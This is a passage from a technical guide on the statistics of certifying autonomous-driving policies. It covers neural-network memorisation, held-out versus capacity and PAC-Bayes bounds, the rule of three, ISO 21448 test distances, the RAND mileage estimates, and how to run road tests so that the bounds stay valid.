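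The experiments don't show that networks trained on real data merely memorise it. Arpit and colleagues trained networks from 100 random starting points and found that, after one pass through the data, many real images were consistently classified correctly or consistently misclassified. Noise images differed much less from one another in how often the networks classified them correctly. The researchers concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) propose a mechanism in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. For each example, there is a direction in which moving the weights would reduce the error, and each training step follows the average of these directions. When many examples share a pattern, their directions add up and the pattern dominates the step. When examples share nothing, the network fits them one by one. Chatterjee and Zielinski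 point out that decision trees behave in the same way, and that this isn't considered mysterious.

Later experiments have made the distinction between memorising and learning less sharp. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly shuffled labels and then attached a simple classifier to their inner layers. In nearly every case, this classifier identified the true classes of new images much more accurately than the network's own output did. Because a car acts on the network's output, an assessor still has to test that output.

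Disagreement between retrained copies of a driving policy in new situations could also be a sign of memorisation. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels. All 20 agreed on the training images but disagreed on new ones, while networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on both. Agreement between copies of a driving policy wouldn't rule out danger, because they could all make the same mistake.

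### The held-out bound

Suppose an assessor fixes the policy and then draws n new cases, such as encounters with other road users, independently from the driving that the certificate covers. Let p be the unknown probability that the policy makes a dangerous decision in one such case. The probability of a case without one is 1 − p. Because the cases are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the probability of n cases without a dangerous decision is

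(1 − p)ⁿ

The assessor looks for the rate u at which this probability is exactly 5%. Setting (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3.0 / n

With 10,000 cases and no failures, u is about 3 in 10,000. Tests with failures require the binomial formula, which is part of the mileage calculation.

This derivation uses neither the number of weights nor the training data. Once the policy is fixed, the calculation uses only whether each new case contains a dangerous decision, so a network with a billion weights and a page of handwritten rules get the same bound from the same test result. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its proofs on the same property. Given the training data, the network is a fixed function and the held-out cases are independent draws.

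A network that memorised its training data fails the held-out test. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the upper bound on the error rate is about 91% for the small Inception trained on random labels and about 15% for the one trained on true labels, which has the same number of weights.

The argument depends on fixing the policy before anyone uses the test cases. If engineers fit the policy to those cases first, the probability of a clean result is no longer (1 − p)ⁿ and may be 100% whatever p is.

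### The capacity bound

A developer can apply the same reasoning to training data, but then has to allow for every network that training might have produced. Suppose there are M possible networks. Any one whose true error rate is above u has at most a (1 − u)ⁿ chance of fitting n examples without error. The chance that at least one such network does so is at most the sum of the separate chances, M(1 − u)ⁿ. Statisticians call this addition a union bound. Setting the sum to 5% gives

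u ≈ (ln M + 3.0) / n

The small Inception has 1,649,402 weights. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible networks, and ln M is 36.6 million. With 50,000 training images and no errors, the formula bounds the error rate at about 732. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous (it excludes nothing). To get a bound of 3 in 10,000, the developer would need either about 122 billion error-free training examples or 10,000 error-free held-out ones.

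Theorists have better measures of capacity, the range of labels that a type of network can fit. Different weights can produce identical behaviour, so it makes sense to count behaviours instead. Rademacher complexity, for example, takes random labels of +1 and −1 and measures how well the best available network matches them, on average. It is near 0 if the networks do no better than chance and 1 if they can match any labels. A standard bound for two classes is

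true error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues come close to measuring this complexity directly. Since the networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, its value is about 1 and the bound is vacuous again. In the comparison by Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bounds based on VC dimension, another classical measure of capacity, and bounds based on the size of the weights also come out as vacuous for deep networks.

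Compression can reduce M. If a developer can describe the trained network in fewer bits, using a code chosen before training, the bound has to allow for fewer networks. But to get a bound of 3 in 10,000 from 50,000 training examples with no errors, the description would have to fit into about 17 bits.

### The limit of uniform convergence

Capacity bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for all the networks under consideration at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that these bounds can fail even when they consider only the networks that training produces.

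In one experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter placed points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point was on. The network made few errors on new random points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these moved points wrong, even when there were 60,000 of them.

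Considered without the network, the moved points are as typical a sample as the original training set, so a uniform bound has to cover samples like them. The network's error on this sample is 100%, although its true error is close to zero. The bound can exclude a small share of samples, but it has to exclude the same ones for every network, and each network has its own bad sample. The bound therefore allows a gap of almost 100% between sample error and true error, even if every network under consideration has a tiny true error. A held-out test avoids this problem because it concerns one network and a sample drawn independently of it.

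Nagarajan and Kolter prove this result only for constructed problems and for bounds that work in both directions, and they leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. But they found a related fault on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one common training set-up, ten times as much training data cut the test error by almost two thirds, while two well-known bounds became nearly five times larger.

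### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory has produced most of the useful bounds from training data. It replaces the count of possible networks with a measure of how much the training data changed the developer's choice. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from this version, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

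kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q ‖ Q₀) + ln(2√n / δ) ] / n

Q₀, the prior, is a probability distribution over networks that the developer fixes before seeing the data. Q, the posterior, is the distribution after training. L̂(Q) is the average error on the n training examples of networks drawn at random from Q, and L(Q) is their average error on new data, which the developer wants to bound. KL(Q ‖ Q₀) measures how far training moved the distribution, and is zero if it didn't move. The small kl compares two error rates a and b:

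kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

It is zero when the two errors are equal and grows as the gap between them widens, so the inequality limits how far the true error can exceed the training error.

In one of García-Pérez and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the training error was 17.4% and KL(Q ‖ Q₀)/n was 0.065. The logarithm adds almost nothing for a data set of that size. The largest b for which kl(0.174 ‖ b) is at most 0.065 is about 0.335, so the certified error is about 33.5%. The error on test images was 16.3%, about half the certified error.

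Even in the best case, the inequality gives a weaker result than a held-out test. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, no errors, δ is 5% and the KL term is zero. The bound is then ln(4,000)/10,000, or about 8.3 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for the held-out test. A KL term of zero would mean that the policy had learned nothing from the data, and each unit of KL adds roughly 1 in 10,000 to the bound.

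The bound applies to a network that draws its weights at random from Q, but a car normally drives with one fixed set of weights. Theorists have methods for converting the guarantee for the random network into one for a fixed network. Developers can also make the bound much tighter by using part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to calculate the bound. On harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, however, García-Pérez and colleagues regard this as equivalent to holding out test data, but more complicated.

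### Bounds for robot control

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies the theory to robots. It treats a whole environment, such as one arrangement of obstacles, as a single training example, and the robot's cost in that environment as the error. The inequality then limits the average cost in new environments from the same source, and the training method minimises this limit directly. The paper applies the method to obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and to a small drone flying among real obstacles.

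This is closer to driving than image classification is, because the policy's own actions affect what it meets next. For a car, n would be the number of separate encounters, perhaps a few dozen in an hour of video that contains 36,000 decisions. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, a 2026 review covering the later work on robots, also stresses that the guarantee depends on how the data were generated.

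*PAC-DP* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes bound as a training objective for diffusion policies, which generate a movement by removing noise step by step. The trained policies succeeded more often than standard ones on manipulation benchmarks and on a real robot arm, particularly with little training data. The higher success rate is a good reason to train this way, but it doesn't bound how often rare failures happen.

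### The tightest results and the rates driving needs

Recent bounds are much better than the old capacity bounds. García-Pérez and colleagues certified errors of at most 31.5% on MNIST and, for a network with 9,946 weights, 73.8% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives an error of 90%. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a certified error of at most 8.78% on MNIST for a network with 4.2 million weights and a test error of 0.82%. A conventional PAC-Bayes bound for the same network is 946.8%. The 2026 figures come from a single preprint and need checking.

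Göring and colleagues certified an error bound of 12.4% for a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They split the training data into five parts and trained a network on each combination of four. For each network, they used the part left out to test a simple classifier that labels an image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. They measured how often this classifier was wrong and how often it disagreed with the network. They then used new, unlabelled images to measure how often the network disagreed with one trained on all the data. The sum of bounds on these three rates is a bound on the error of the network trained on all the data.

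Their tightest bound for CIFAR-10 is 1.4%. To get it, they took a network trained on other images, left it unchanged, and used about 80% of the CIFAR-10 images as examples for the nearest-neighbour classifier. They tested the classifier on the remaining 20%, so the 1.4% is a held-out bound.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) claims useful bounds for networks exactly as trained, while Bazinet and colleagues call those guarantees vacuous. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), several PAC-Bayes inequalities gave different certificates for the same models, and Olivier Catoni's gave the tightest. García-Pérez and colleagues describe even the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking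 of all the ways* (2026) repeats that assessment.

None of these results is close to what driving needs. The limit of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles, as converted earlier, is about 8 per 100 million decisions. An error rate of 1.4% is about 170,000 times higher and would mean 17 dangerous decisions a mile. This compares only the scale of the numbers, because a misclassified photograph isn't a dangerous decision.

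A held-out test of 10,000 decisions would also be far too small. But its bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of cases and has no term for the network. 30,000 miles without a dangerous decision are enough to reach the limit.

### Test data that the policy has already seen

Memorisation undermines a test when the test data leak into training. If a developer trains a network on 10,000 recorded encounters and tests it on the same 10,000, it could make no dangerous decisions simply because it has memorised them.

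Leaks are often less obvious. Engineers who split a driving log at random, frame by frame, put nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. The six rulings in Salako and Muhammad's log all concern one tracked object, and a random split could put three in training and three in the test. Assigning whole drives to one set or the other is safer. Retraining on awkward moments from the road, as Waymo does, also causes a leak if those moments came from test miles, because those miles become training data for the next version.

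A pretrained component can also have been trained on the test data. Göring and colleagues require the training data for their frozen network to be independent of the test data. A developer who builds a policy on a vision-language model trained on web video may be unable to confirm that a public collection of driving scenes meets this requirement. Data from drives made after the developer stops changing the policy can't have been used to train the policy or any of its components.

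New drives on the streets where the fleet trained are the right test if the certificate covers only those streets. If it covers a whole city, testers who use only the training routes would mistake what the policy has memorised about those routes for skill at driving in the city.

Tuning on a fixed set of scenarios causes a milder form of the same problem. The network never trains on the scenarios, but engineers adjust its settings until it passes them. Even choosing when to stop training can matter. Without regularisation, Inception V3 finished training at 59.80% accuracy on ImageNet's test images but had reached 63.16% earlier in training. Zhang and colleagues call this gain only potential, because anyone who uses a test set to choose the stopping point needs a second, isolated one to measure the result.

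### Choosing among 1,000 versions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a policy, all fixed in advance, and runs them on one shared set of recorded or simulated cases, intending to certify one that makes no dangerous decisions. If the number of cases is 3.0 divided by the limit, and every version's rate of dangerous decisions is just above the limit, on average about 50 versions will pass, and the developer could certify any of them.

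The union bound corrects for this. With a limit L and n cases, the chance that at least one version above the limit passes is at most 1,000(1 − L)ⁿ. To keep it to 5%, each version's chance must be at most 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. The required sample is then

n ≈ ln(20,000) / L ≈ 9.9 / L

instead of 3.0/L. For a limit of one dangerous decision per 10,000 cases, the test grows from 30,000 cases to 99,000.

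This is the capacity formula again, with M = 1,000 instead of 2 to the power of 52.8 million. The amount of testing required grows slowly with the number of versions, from 5.3/L for ten to 16.8/L for a million. The versions needn't be independent, but if they are nearly identical, they will fail on the same cases and the correction will be larger than necessary.

Using fresh data usually takes less effort. The developer can choose the best version with any existing scenario set, then test only that version on 30,000 new cases. The number of rejected versions does not affect the bound, because the new cases had no influence on the choice.

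### Reusing the test after seeing the results

In practice, engineers look at the results before writing the next version, so the union bound must cover every version they might have written, including those they would have written after seeing different results.

Suppose a team tests 20 versions in turn and learns each time only whether the new one beat the best so far. The first version is fixed, the second can take two forms depending on the answer, the third four, and so on. That makes about a million possible versions, so the team needs 16.9/L failure-free cases, compared with 6.0/L if it had fixed the 20 versions in advance.

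More detailed feedback weakens the bound far more. If the team sees which of 10,000 cases the policy failed, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible lists of failures, and each could lead to a different next version. A clean result on the second attempt then supports a bound of only 50% on the failure rate. The bound has to be this weak because the team could store the correct answer to each failed case in a table and pass the test without changing the policy's behaviour in any other case.

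Total scores alone can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 policies toss a coin to decide whether to brake in each of 10,000 recorded scenes, where braking is either right or wrong. The best policy will score about 51.6%. A developer could instead reverse the decisions of every policy that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote would be right in about 60% of the recorded scenes but only 50% of new ones. Each score gives a little information about the correct answers in the recorded scenes, and the vote combines this information.

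These are worst cases, and a team that reuses its scenarios in good faith may do little harm. But the score on the reused set doesn't show how much harm the reuse has done. A new sample, drawn after the team has fixed the version, makes the 3.0/L calculation valid again, however the team arrived at that version. It doesn't correct for events that reviewers miss or for a test fleet that avoids difficult roads. Once its results have influenced another version, the new sample is no longer held out. Repeated attempts need a separate correction, even if each one uses fresh miles.

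### Rare situations

Good average generalisation can hide failures in a rare situation, as the average limit did with emergency vehicles. Suppose one case in 10,000 involves a police officer directing traffic against the lights, and the policy always gets these cases wrong and all others right. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. It still has a 37% chance of passing a test of 10,000 cases without a failure, because that is the chance that no such officer appears in the test.

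Memorisation may also be most likely in rare situations. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that a network fits an example individually when that example shares no pattern with others. If the training data contain only one officer at one junction, the policy might memorise that scene and learn nothing about officers. It would then make the wrong decision when an officer appears at another junction, despite having fitted the training scene correctly. The experiments with partly random labels show that a network can memorise such exceptions and still perform well on most new data.

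Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained networks follow a simple rule overall, with small irregularities on unlikely inputs, and that where these irregularities occur depends on the training data. If that is true of driving policies, retraining would move some of the errors, so a list of version 5.2's failures wouldn't show where version 5.3 fails.

To set a separate limit on the failure rate in a rare situation, the assessor needs test cases of that situation. To show with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most 10% of encounters with an officer directing traffic, the assessor needs 29 such encounters without a failure. If one in 10,000 randomly sampled driving cases includes such an encounter, it would take about 290,000 cases to collect 29.

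## Calculate the bound from test miles

The held-out bound in the last section is calculated from cases, each of which either contains a dangerous decision or doesn't. Road tests usually measure miles, and a mile can contain several dangerous decisions, so assessors use the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of each possible number of events when they occur independently at a constant average rate. With either method, if the test finds no dangerous decisions, the 95% upper confidence bound is about three divided by the number of cases or miles.

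### A test without events

Suppose a car makes r dangerous decisions per mile on average and drives m miles, so the expected number is rm. Cut the drive into N stretches, each too short to contain two events. Each stretch contains an event with probability rm/N, so the probability that none of them does is

(1 − rm/N)^N ≈ e^(−rm)

and the approximation improves as N grows. Setting this probability to 5%, as in the held-out test, gives the bound u:

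e^(−um) = 0.05, so u = ln(20)/m ≈ 3.0/m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30,000 clean miles, it gives a bound of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles. At other confidence levels, the three becomes 4.6 (99%), 2.3 (90%) or 0.7 (50%).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use the same approximation for software that processes a fixed number of inputs per second. Under this approximation, an assessor gains nothing by dividing the same drive into smaller units. With 1,200 decisions in a mile, as in the earlier conversion, both the bound and the limit are 1,200 times smaller per decision than per mile.

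The choice of distribution matters only in small samples. In the earlier example of an officer directing traffic, it took 29 encounters without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 10%. The binomial formula gives a bound of 9.8% for those encounters, while the Poisson formula gives 10.3%, which is over the limit. The binomial is correct here because each encounter either contains a failure or doesn't.

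### A test with events

If the car makes k dangerous decisions, the assessor looks for the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 5%. Writing μ for um, the expected number of events at that rate, the equation is

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/k!) = 0.05

and the bound is u = μ/m. No simple formula gives μ, but it equals half the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom, which any spreadsheet can calculate. For n separate cases instead of miles, the assessor solves the binomial version for u, adding the terms from i = 0 to k:

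Σ [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The table gives μ for up to three events, and the resulting bound for a test of 60,000 miles.

| Dangerous decisions in the test | Expected number at the bound (μ) | Bound after 60,000 miles, per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 1.29 |

A car that makes two dangerous decisions in 60,000 miles has an observed rate of one per 30,000 miles. It still narrowly fails a limit of one per 10,000, because a car slightly above that limit would make two or fewer in the same distance more than 5% of the time. The bound is about three times the observed rate after two events, but would be only 18% above it after 100.

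### The ISO 21448 distance formula

ISO 21448 turns the zero-event calculation round to give the distance a developer must drive. Betschinske and colleagues write it as

τ = −ln(α) / A

where τ is the distance, A is the accepted event rate and α is the accepted probability that a system above that rate will pass. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and τ is 3.0/A. The standard itself uses α for the confidence, so 0.95 would be the corresponding value there. An engineer who put 0.95 into the version above would get 513 miles instead of 30,000 for a limit of one event per 10,000 miles.

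The formula assumes that two events never happen at the same moment, that the expected number of events grows in proportion to distance, and that one event makes another neither more nor less likely. None of these assumptions holds exactly for driving. One misjudgement can endanger two cyclists, driving through a school zone is riskier at 8 a.m. than at midnight, and a car that misreads a temporary road marking will probably misread it on every pass. The later section on running the test deals with such correlated miles. The developer also has to argue that the test routes cover the relevant situations, known and unknown, because the formula doesn't account for coverage.

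ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in the standard's example at 67% and say that raising it to 99% would multiply the required distance by 4.6. These figures don't quite match, because going from 67% to 99% multiplies the distance by about 4.2. A factor of 4.6 corresponds to a starting level of 63%, which is the confidence a developer gets from driving, without an event, the average distance between events for a car exactly at the limit. Both levels are far below 95%, and a car at the limit would pass such a test about a third of the time or more.

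Bev Littlewood and David Wright derived the formula with Bayesian statistics. If an assessor starts by treating every event rate as equally plausible, the Bayesian calculation gives the same distance as the classical one. An assessor with better information could start with different assumptions, as described in the section on earlier evidence.

### From a limit to a test plan

For the earlier limit of one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles, the formula requires 30,000 clean miles. With 20 cars, each driving eight hours a day at an average of 15 miles an hour, the developer covers 2,400 miles a day and finishes in 13 days.

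Testing directly for serious injuries, with the accepted limit of one per 10 million miles, would take 30 million miles without one, or 34 years with the same 20 cars. Counting dangerous decisions instead makes the test 1,000 times shorter, but relies on the uncertain estimate that one in 1,000 dangerous decisions leads to a serious injury.

If the car makes one dangerous decision during the 30,000 miles, it fails the test, and the bound rises to 4.74/30,000, or about one per 6,300 miles. The developer can't then extend the test to 47,400 miles, which would have allowed one dangerous decision if chosen in advance, because that would give a bad car a second chance to pass.

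### How often a good car passes

The confidence level limits how often a bad car passes, but a developer also wants to know how often a good one will. In a zero-event test at 95% confidence, a car whose rate of dangerous decisions is exactly at the limit would make 3.0 of them on average. A car at half the limit would average 1.5, so its probability of making none and passing is e^(−1.5), or 22%. A car at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. A developer who plans a zero-event test therefore needs a car much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

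Allowing some events makes a good car more likely to pass, but the test then takes more miles. In the table, the limit is again one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles, and a car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing in every row. The tester has to choose a row before starting.

| Events allowed | Miles required | Chance of passing at half the limit | At a quarter of the limit | At a tenth of the limit |
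|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 87% | 99% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a car's true event rate is a tenth of the limit, the first extra 17,400 miles are worth driving because they cut its chance of failing from 26% to 8%. A car with a rate of half the limit needs a test more than six times as long as the zero-event test to have an 80% chance of passing. A developer that suspects its car is only that good may find it cheaper to improve the car first.

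Butler and Finelli show the same trade-off by comparing a good system, which should run for 10 billion hours between failures, with a bad one that fails ten times as often. They fix the chance of rejecting the good system at 5% and calculate how often the bad one passes. It passes more than half the time if the test stops at the first failure. Continuing to the third failure lowers that to 1 or 2% but triples the expected testing time. No choice of pass mark avoids this, because only observing more failures can distinguish the two systems.

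### The RAND mileages

The best-known application to driving is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by this rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Kalra and Paddock knew of no test fleet that large at the time.

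That distance is enough only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock consider it a lower limit and also calculate the miles needed for two more demanding claims. All figures in the table use 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
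| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row depends on how many deaths the researchers need to observe. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so the relative error shrinks as the count grows. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 20%, they need (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

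For the third row, the test has to distinguish two similar death counts. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 43. Random variation can easily hide a difference of 11, so only half of such tests would show that the cars are safer. Raising that share to 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the cars are only 5% safer, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 nearly 10,000 years. The "hundreds of billions of miles" often quoted from the report comes from this case.

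These larger figures come from an approximation that needs more than about 30 events. For cars twice as safe as human drivers, the exact method in the previous table is better. It allows up to 12 deaths in about 1.8 billion miles, and the cars have an 82% chance of passing.

Kalra and Paddock also point out that all their distances are too short, because they treat the human rate as a known constant. Allowing for uncertainty in both the human rate and the policy's rate would take more miles. The human rate is uncertain because drivers fail to report many injuries and crashes. The death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting people in crashes.

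### The argument about ultra-high reliability

Software engineers debated this for aircraft long before anyone applied the argument to cars. Civil aviation requires some flight systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such system each has about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. They doubt that anyone can show complex software meets it.

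Their calculation starts from an observer with no prior opinion of the software. After it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand hours without failure gives even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer has to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion with classical statistics. If a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

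Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't close the gap either. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving rare ones like the 5,000-year bugs at IBM. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from another program to the reliability aviation needs. They found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

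Multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts is a shortcut that works only if the parts fail independently. For example, if a driving policy makes one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles and a separate checker misses one in 10,000 dangerous decisions, multiplying gives a combined rate of one per 100 million miles. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written versions of a program, 27 in all, failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version, as a pedestrian in dark clothing may be for both policy and checker. Butler and Finelli add that testing for independence takes too long. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If this actually happens once in 10 million hours, testers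 would need more than 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of noticing.

The argument applies equally to learned driving policies, but how much it matters depends on the rate being tested. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. At 25 miles an hour, the human death rate is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, slightly above that limit. The EU's indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours equals the limit, and at 30 miles an hour, testing a policy against it would take about 900 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of one death per 10 billion miles, which would take 30 billion miles to test. But one dangerous decision per 10,000 miles is 2.5 per 1,000 hours at 25 miles an hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. Twenty cars can test that rate in two weeks.

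Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit of what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. They object to readers who credit them with a fixed number beyond which testing is useless. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely run more than ten copies of an expensive system, but a taxi company can run the same software in thousands of cars. A thousand cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would cover 275 million miles in 15 months. A fleet that size would already be in public service, however, so the company would be collecting the evidence after release. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would die in that time.

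### Objections to the RAND calculation

Within days of the report's release, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Bishop (2016) says in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, a million miles in total, would be enough. Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million miles.

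Bishop's objection succeeds if the claim is about crashes, but it doesn't establish the death rate unless the same proportion of crashes are fatal for automated cars as for human drivers. At the 2013 rates, there was one death for every 174 reported crashes. An automated fleet with half as many crashes per mile, but one death for every 80, would kill more people per mile than human drivers do. Such a fleet seems unlikely but possible, because a policy could avoid most minor collisions and still fail to detect a pedestrian at night. The later section on near misses and crashes examines what evidence could support converting a crash rate into a death rate.

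One crash can kill several people, so deaths aren't independent events, and the calculation should count fatal crashes instead. This makes the test slightly longer, because fatal crashes are rarer than deaths. In the United States the difference is a little under 10%.

Critics also say the average human driver is the wrong standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. According to figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes. If a regulator left those crashes out and ignored the small share of miles that drunk people drive, the benchmark would fall to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and the zero-death test would grow to roughly 470 million miles. City taxis would need another benchmark. The criticism is reasonable, and Kalra and Paddock accept that their method can use other benchmarks, but a stricter one strengthens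 their conclusion.

Lowering the confidence level shortens the test. Car makers sometimes accept 50% for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a car exactly at the human death rate would pass half the time. A regulator might accept that risk for a small trial that it can stop quickly, and Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. But 50% confidence would be a weak basis for approving millions of cars.

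The most serious objection is to the assumption of a constant event rate. Developers keep changing the software, so a single version may never drive 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues make this point against the RAND method, and also object that it ignores what engineers know about a car before its road test. Because the software changes, an assessor can't put a fleet's total mileage, such as the more than 200 million miles Waymo has driven, into the formula as if one version had driven it all. This doesn't mean the latest version needs fewer miles. Most repairs probably make the car safer, but a repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Without other evidence, the assessor has to start counting from zero for each new version.

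## Run the test so that the bound holds

The formulas in the last section hold only if the tester fixes the software, the event rule and the stopping point before the first mile, and if the miles are a fair sample of real use. A developer who breaks one of these conditions can still get a bound from the formulas that looks valid. But most breaches leave signs in the test data that an assessor can check for.

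### The order of work

The developer first freezes the software and records a cryptographic hash of the network's weights, the fixed code and the maps. The hash is a short string that changes if the files change at all, and each car logs it at every start. If a second hash appears in the log, more than one version drove the test miles. If a serious fault appears during the test, the developer should repair it, but the repaired version needs a new test.

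Next, the assessor writes down the event rule and leaves a dated copy with someone outside the project. An exemption dated after the first suspected event and worded to fit only that event strongly suggests that someone changed the rule to avoid counting it.

The assessor then samples the routes and conditions and sets a stopping rule, which covers the distance, the number of events allowed, and what happens if a storm or a recall interrupts the test. If a test ends at 41,300 miles and that distance isn't in any plan, someone probably stopped it when the result looked good.

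During the test, the cars log every mile, including those from aborted trips. Missing records are rarely random, because a crash that cuts the power can also destroy the recording of the crash. If the odometers show 30,000 miles and the logs only 29,400, the assessor has to account for the other 600. A cautious assessor counts each unexplained gap as a dangerous decision unless a second recorder shows otherwise. Gaps that begin just after hard braking are especially suspicious.

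Finally, reviewers judge the recorded events without knowing the software version or the running total. In a zero-event test, one ruling can decide whether the developer passes, so a reviewer who knows the total is under pressure. If reviewers call fewer borderline clips dangerous as the count approaches the allowed number, they have probably learned the total. A developer may appeal a ruling to a second panel, but that panel should also re-examine some clips that the first panel judged safe, because appeals alone can only lower the count.

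### Extending a failed test

Suppose the plan allows no dangerous decisions in 30,000 miles, a distance over which a car exactly at the limit would make 3.00 on average. The car being tested makes one, and the developer then extends the test to 47,400 miles, the distance for a test that allows one. A car at the limit would make 4.74 on average over that distance.

A car at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at 30,000 miles. It has a 15% chance of making exactly one dangerous decision by then, and a 17.4% chance of driving the next 17,400 miles without another. Multiplying the last two gives an extra 2.6% chance of passing, so the plan as carried out passes such a car 7.6% of the time. If the developer also allows extensions to 63,000 and 77,500 miles, the distances for two and three events, the chance rises to about 11%. With unlimited extensions, the car would eventually pass, because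 random variation would at some point leave its count at or below the pass mark.

Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a standard test. A total distance that matches a later row of the mileage table instead of the registered plan is a sign of an extension. The developer can stop early after a failure without harm. A car that makes one dangerous decision per 1,000 miles will usually fail a zero-event test within a few thousand miles.

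### Tests that allow continuous checking

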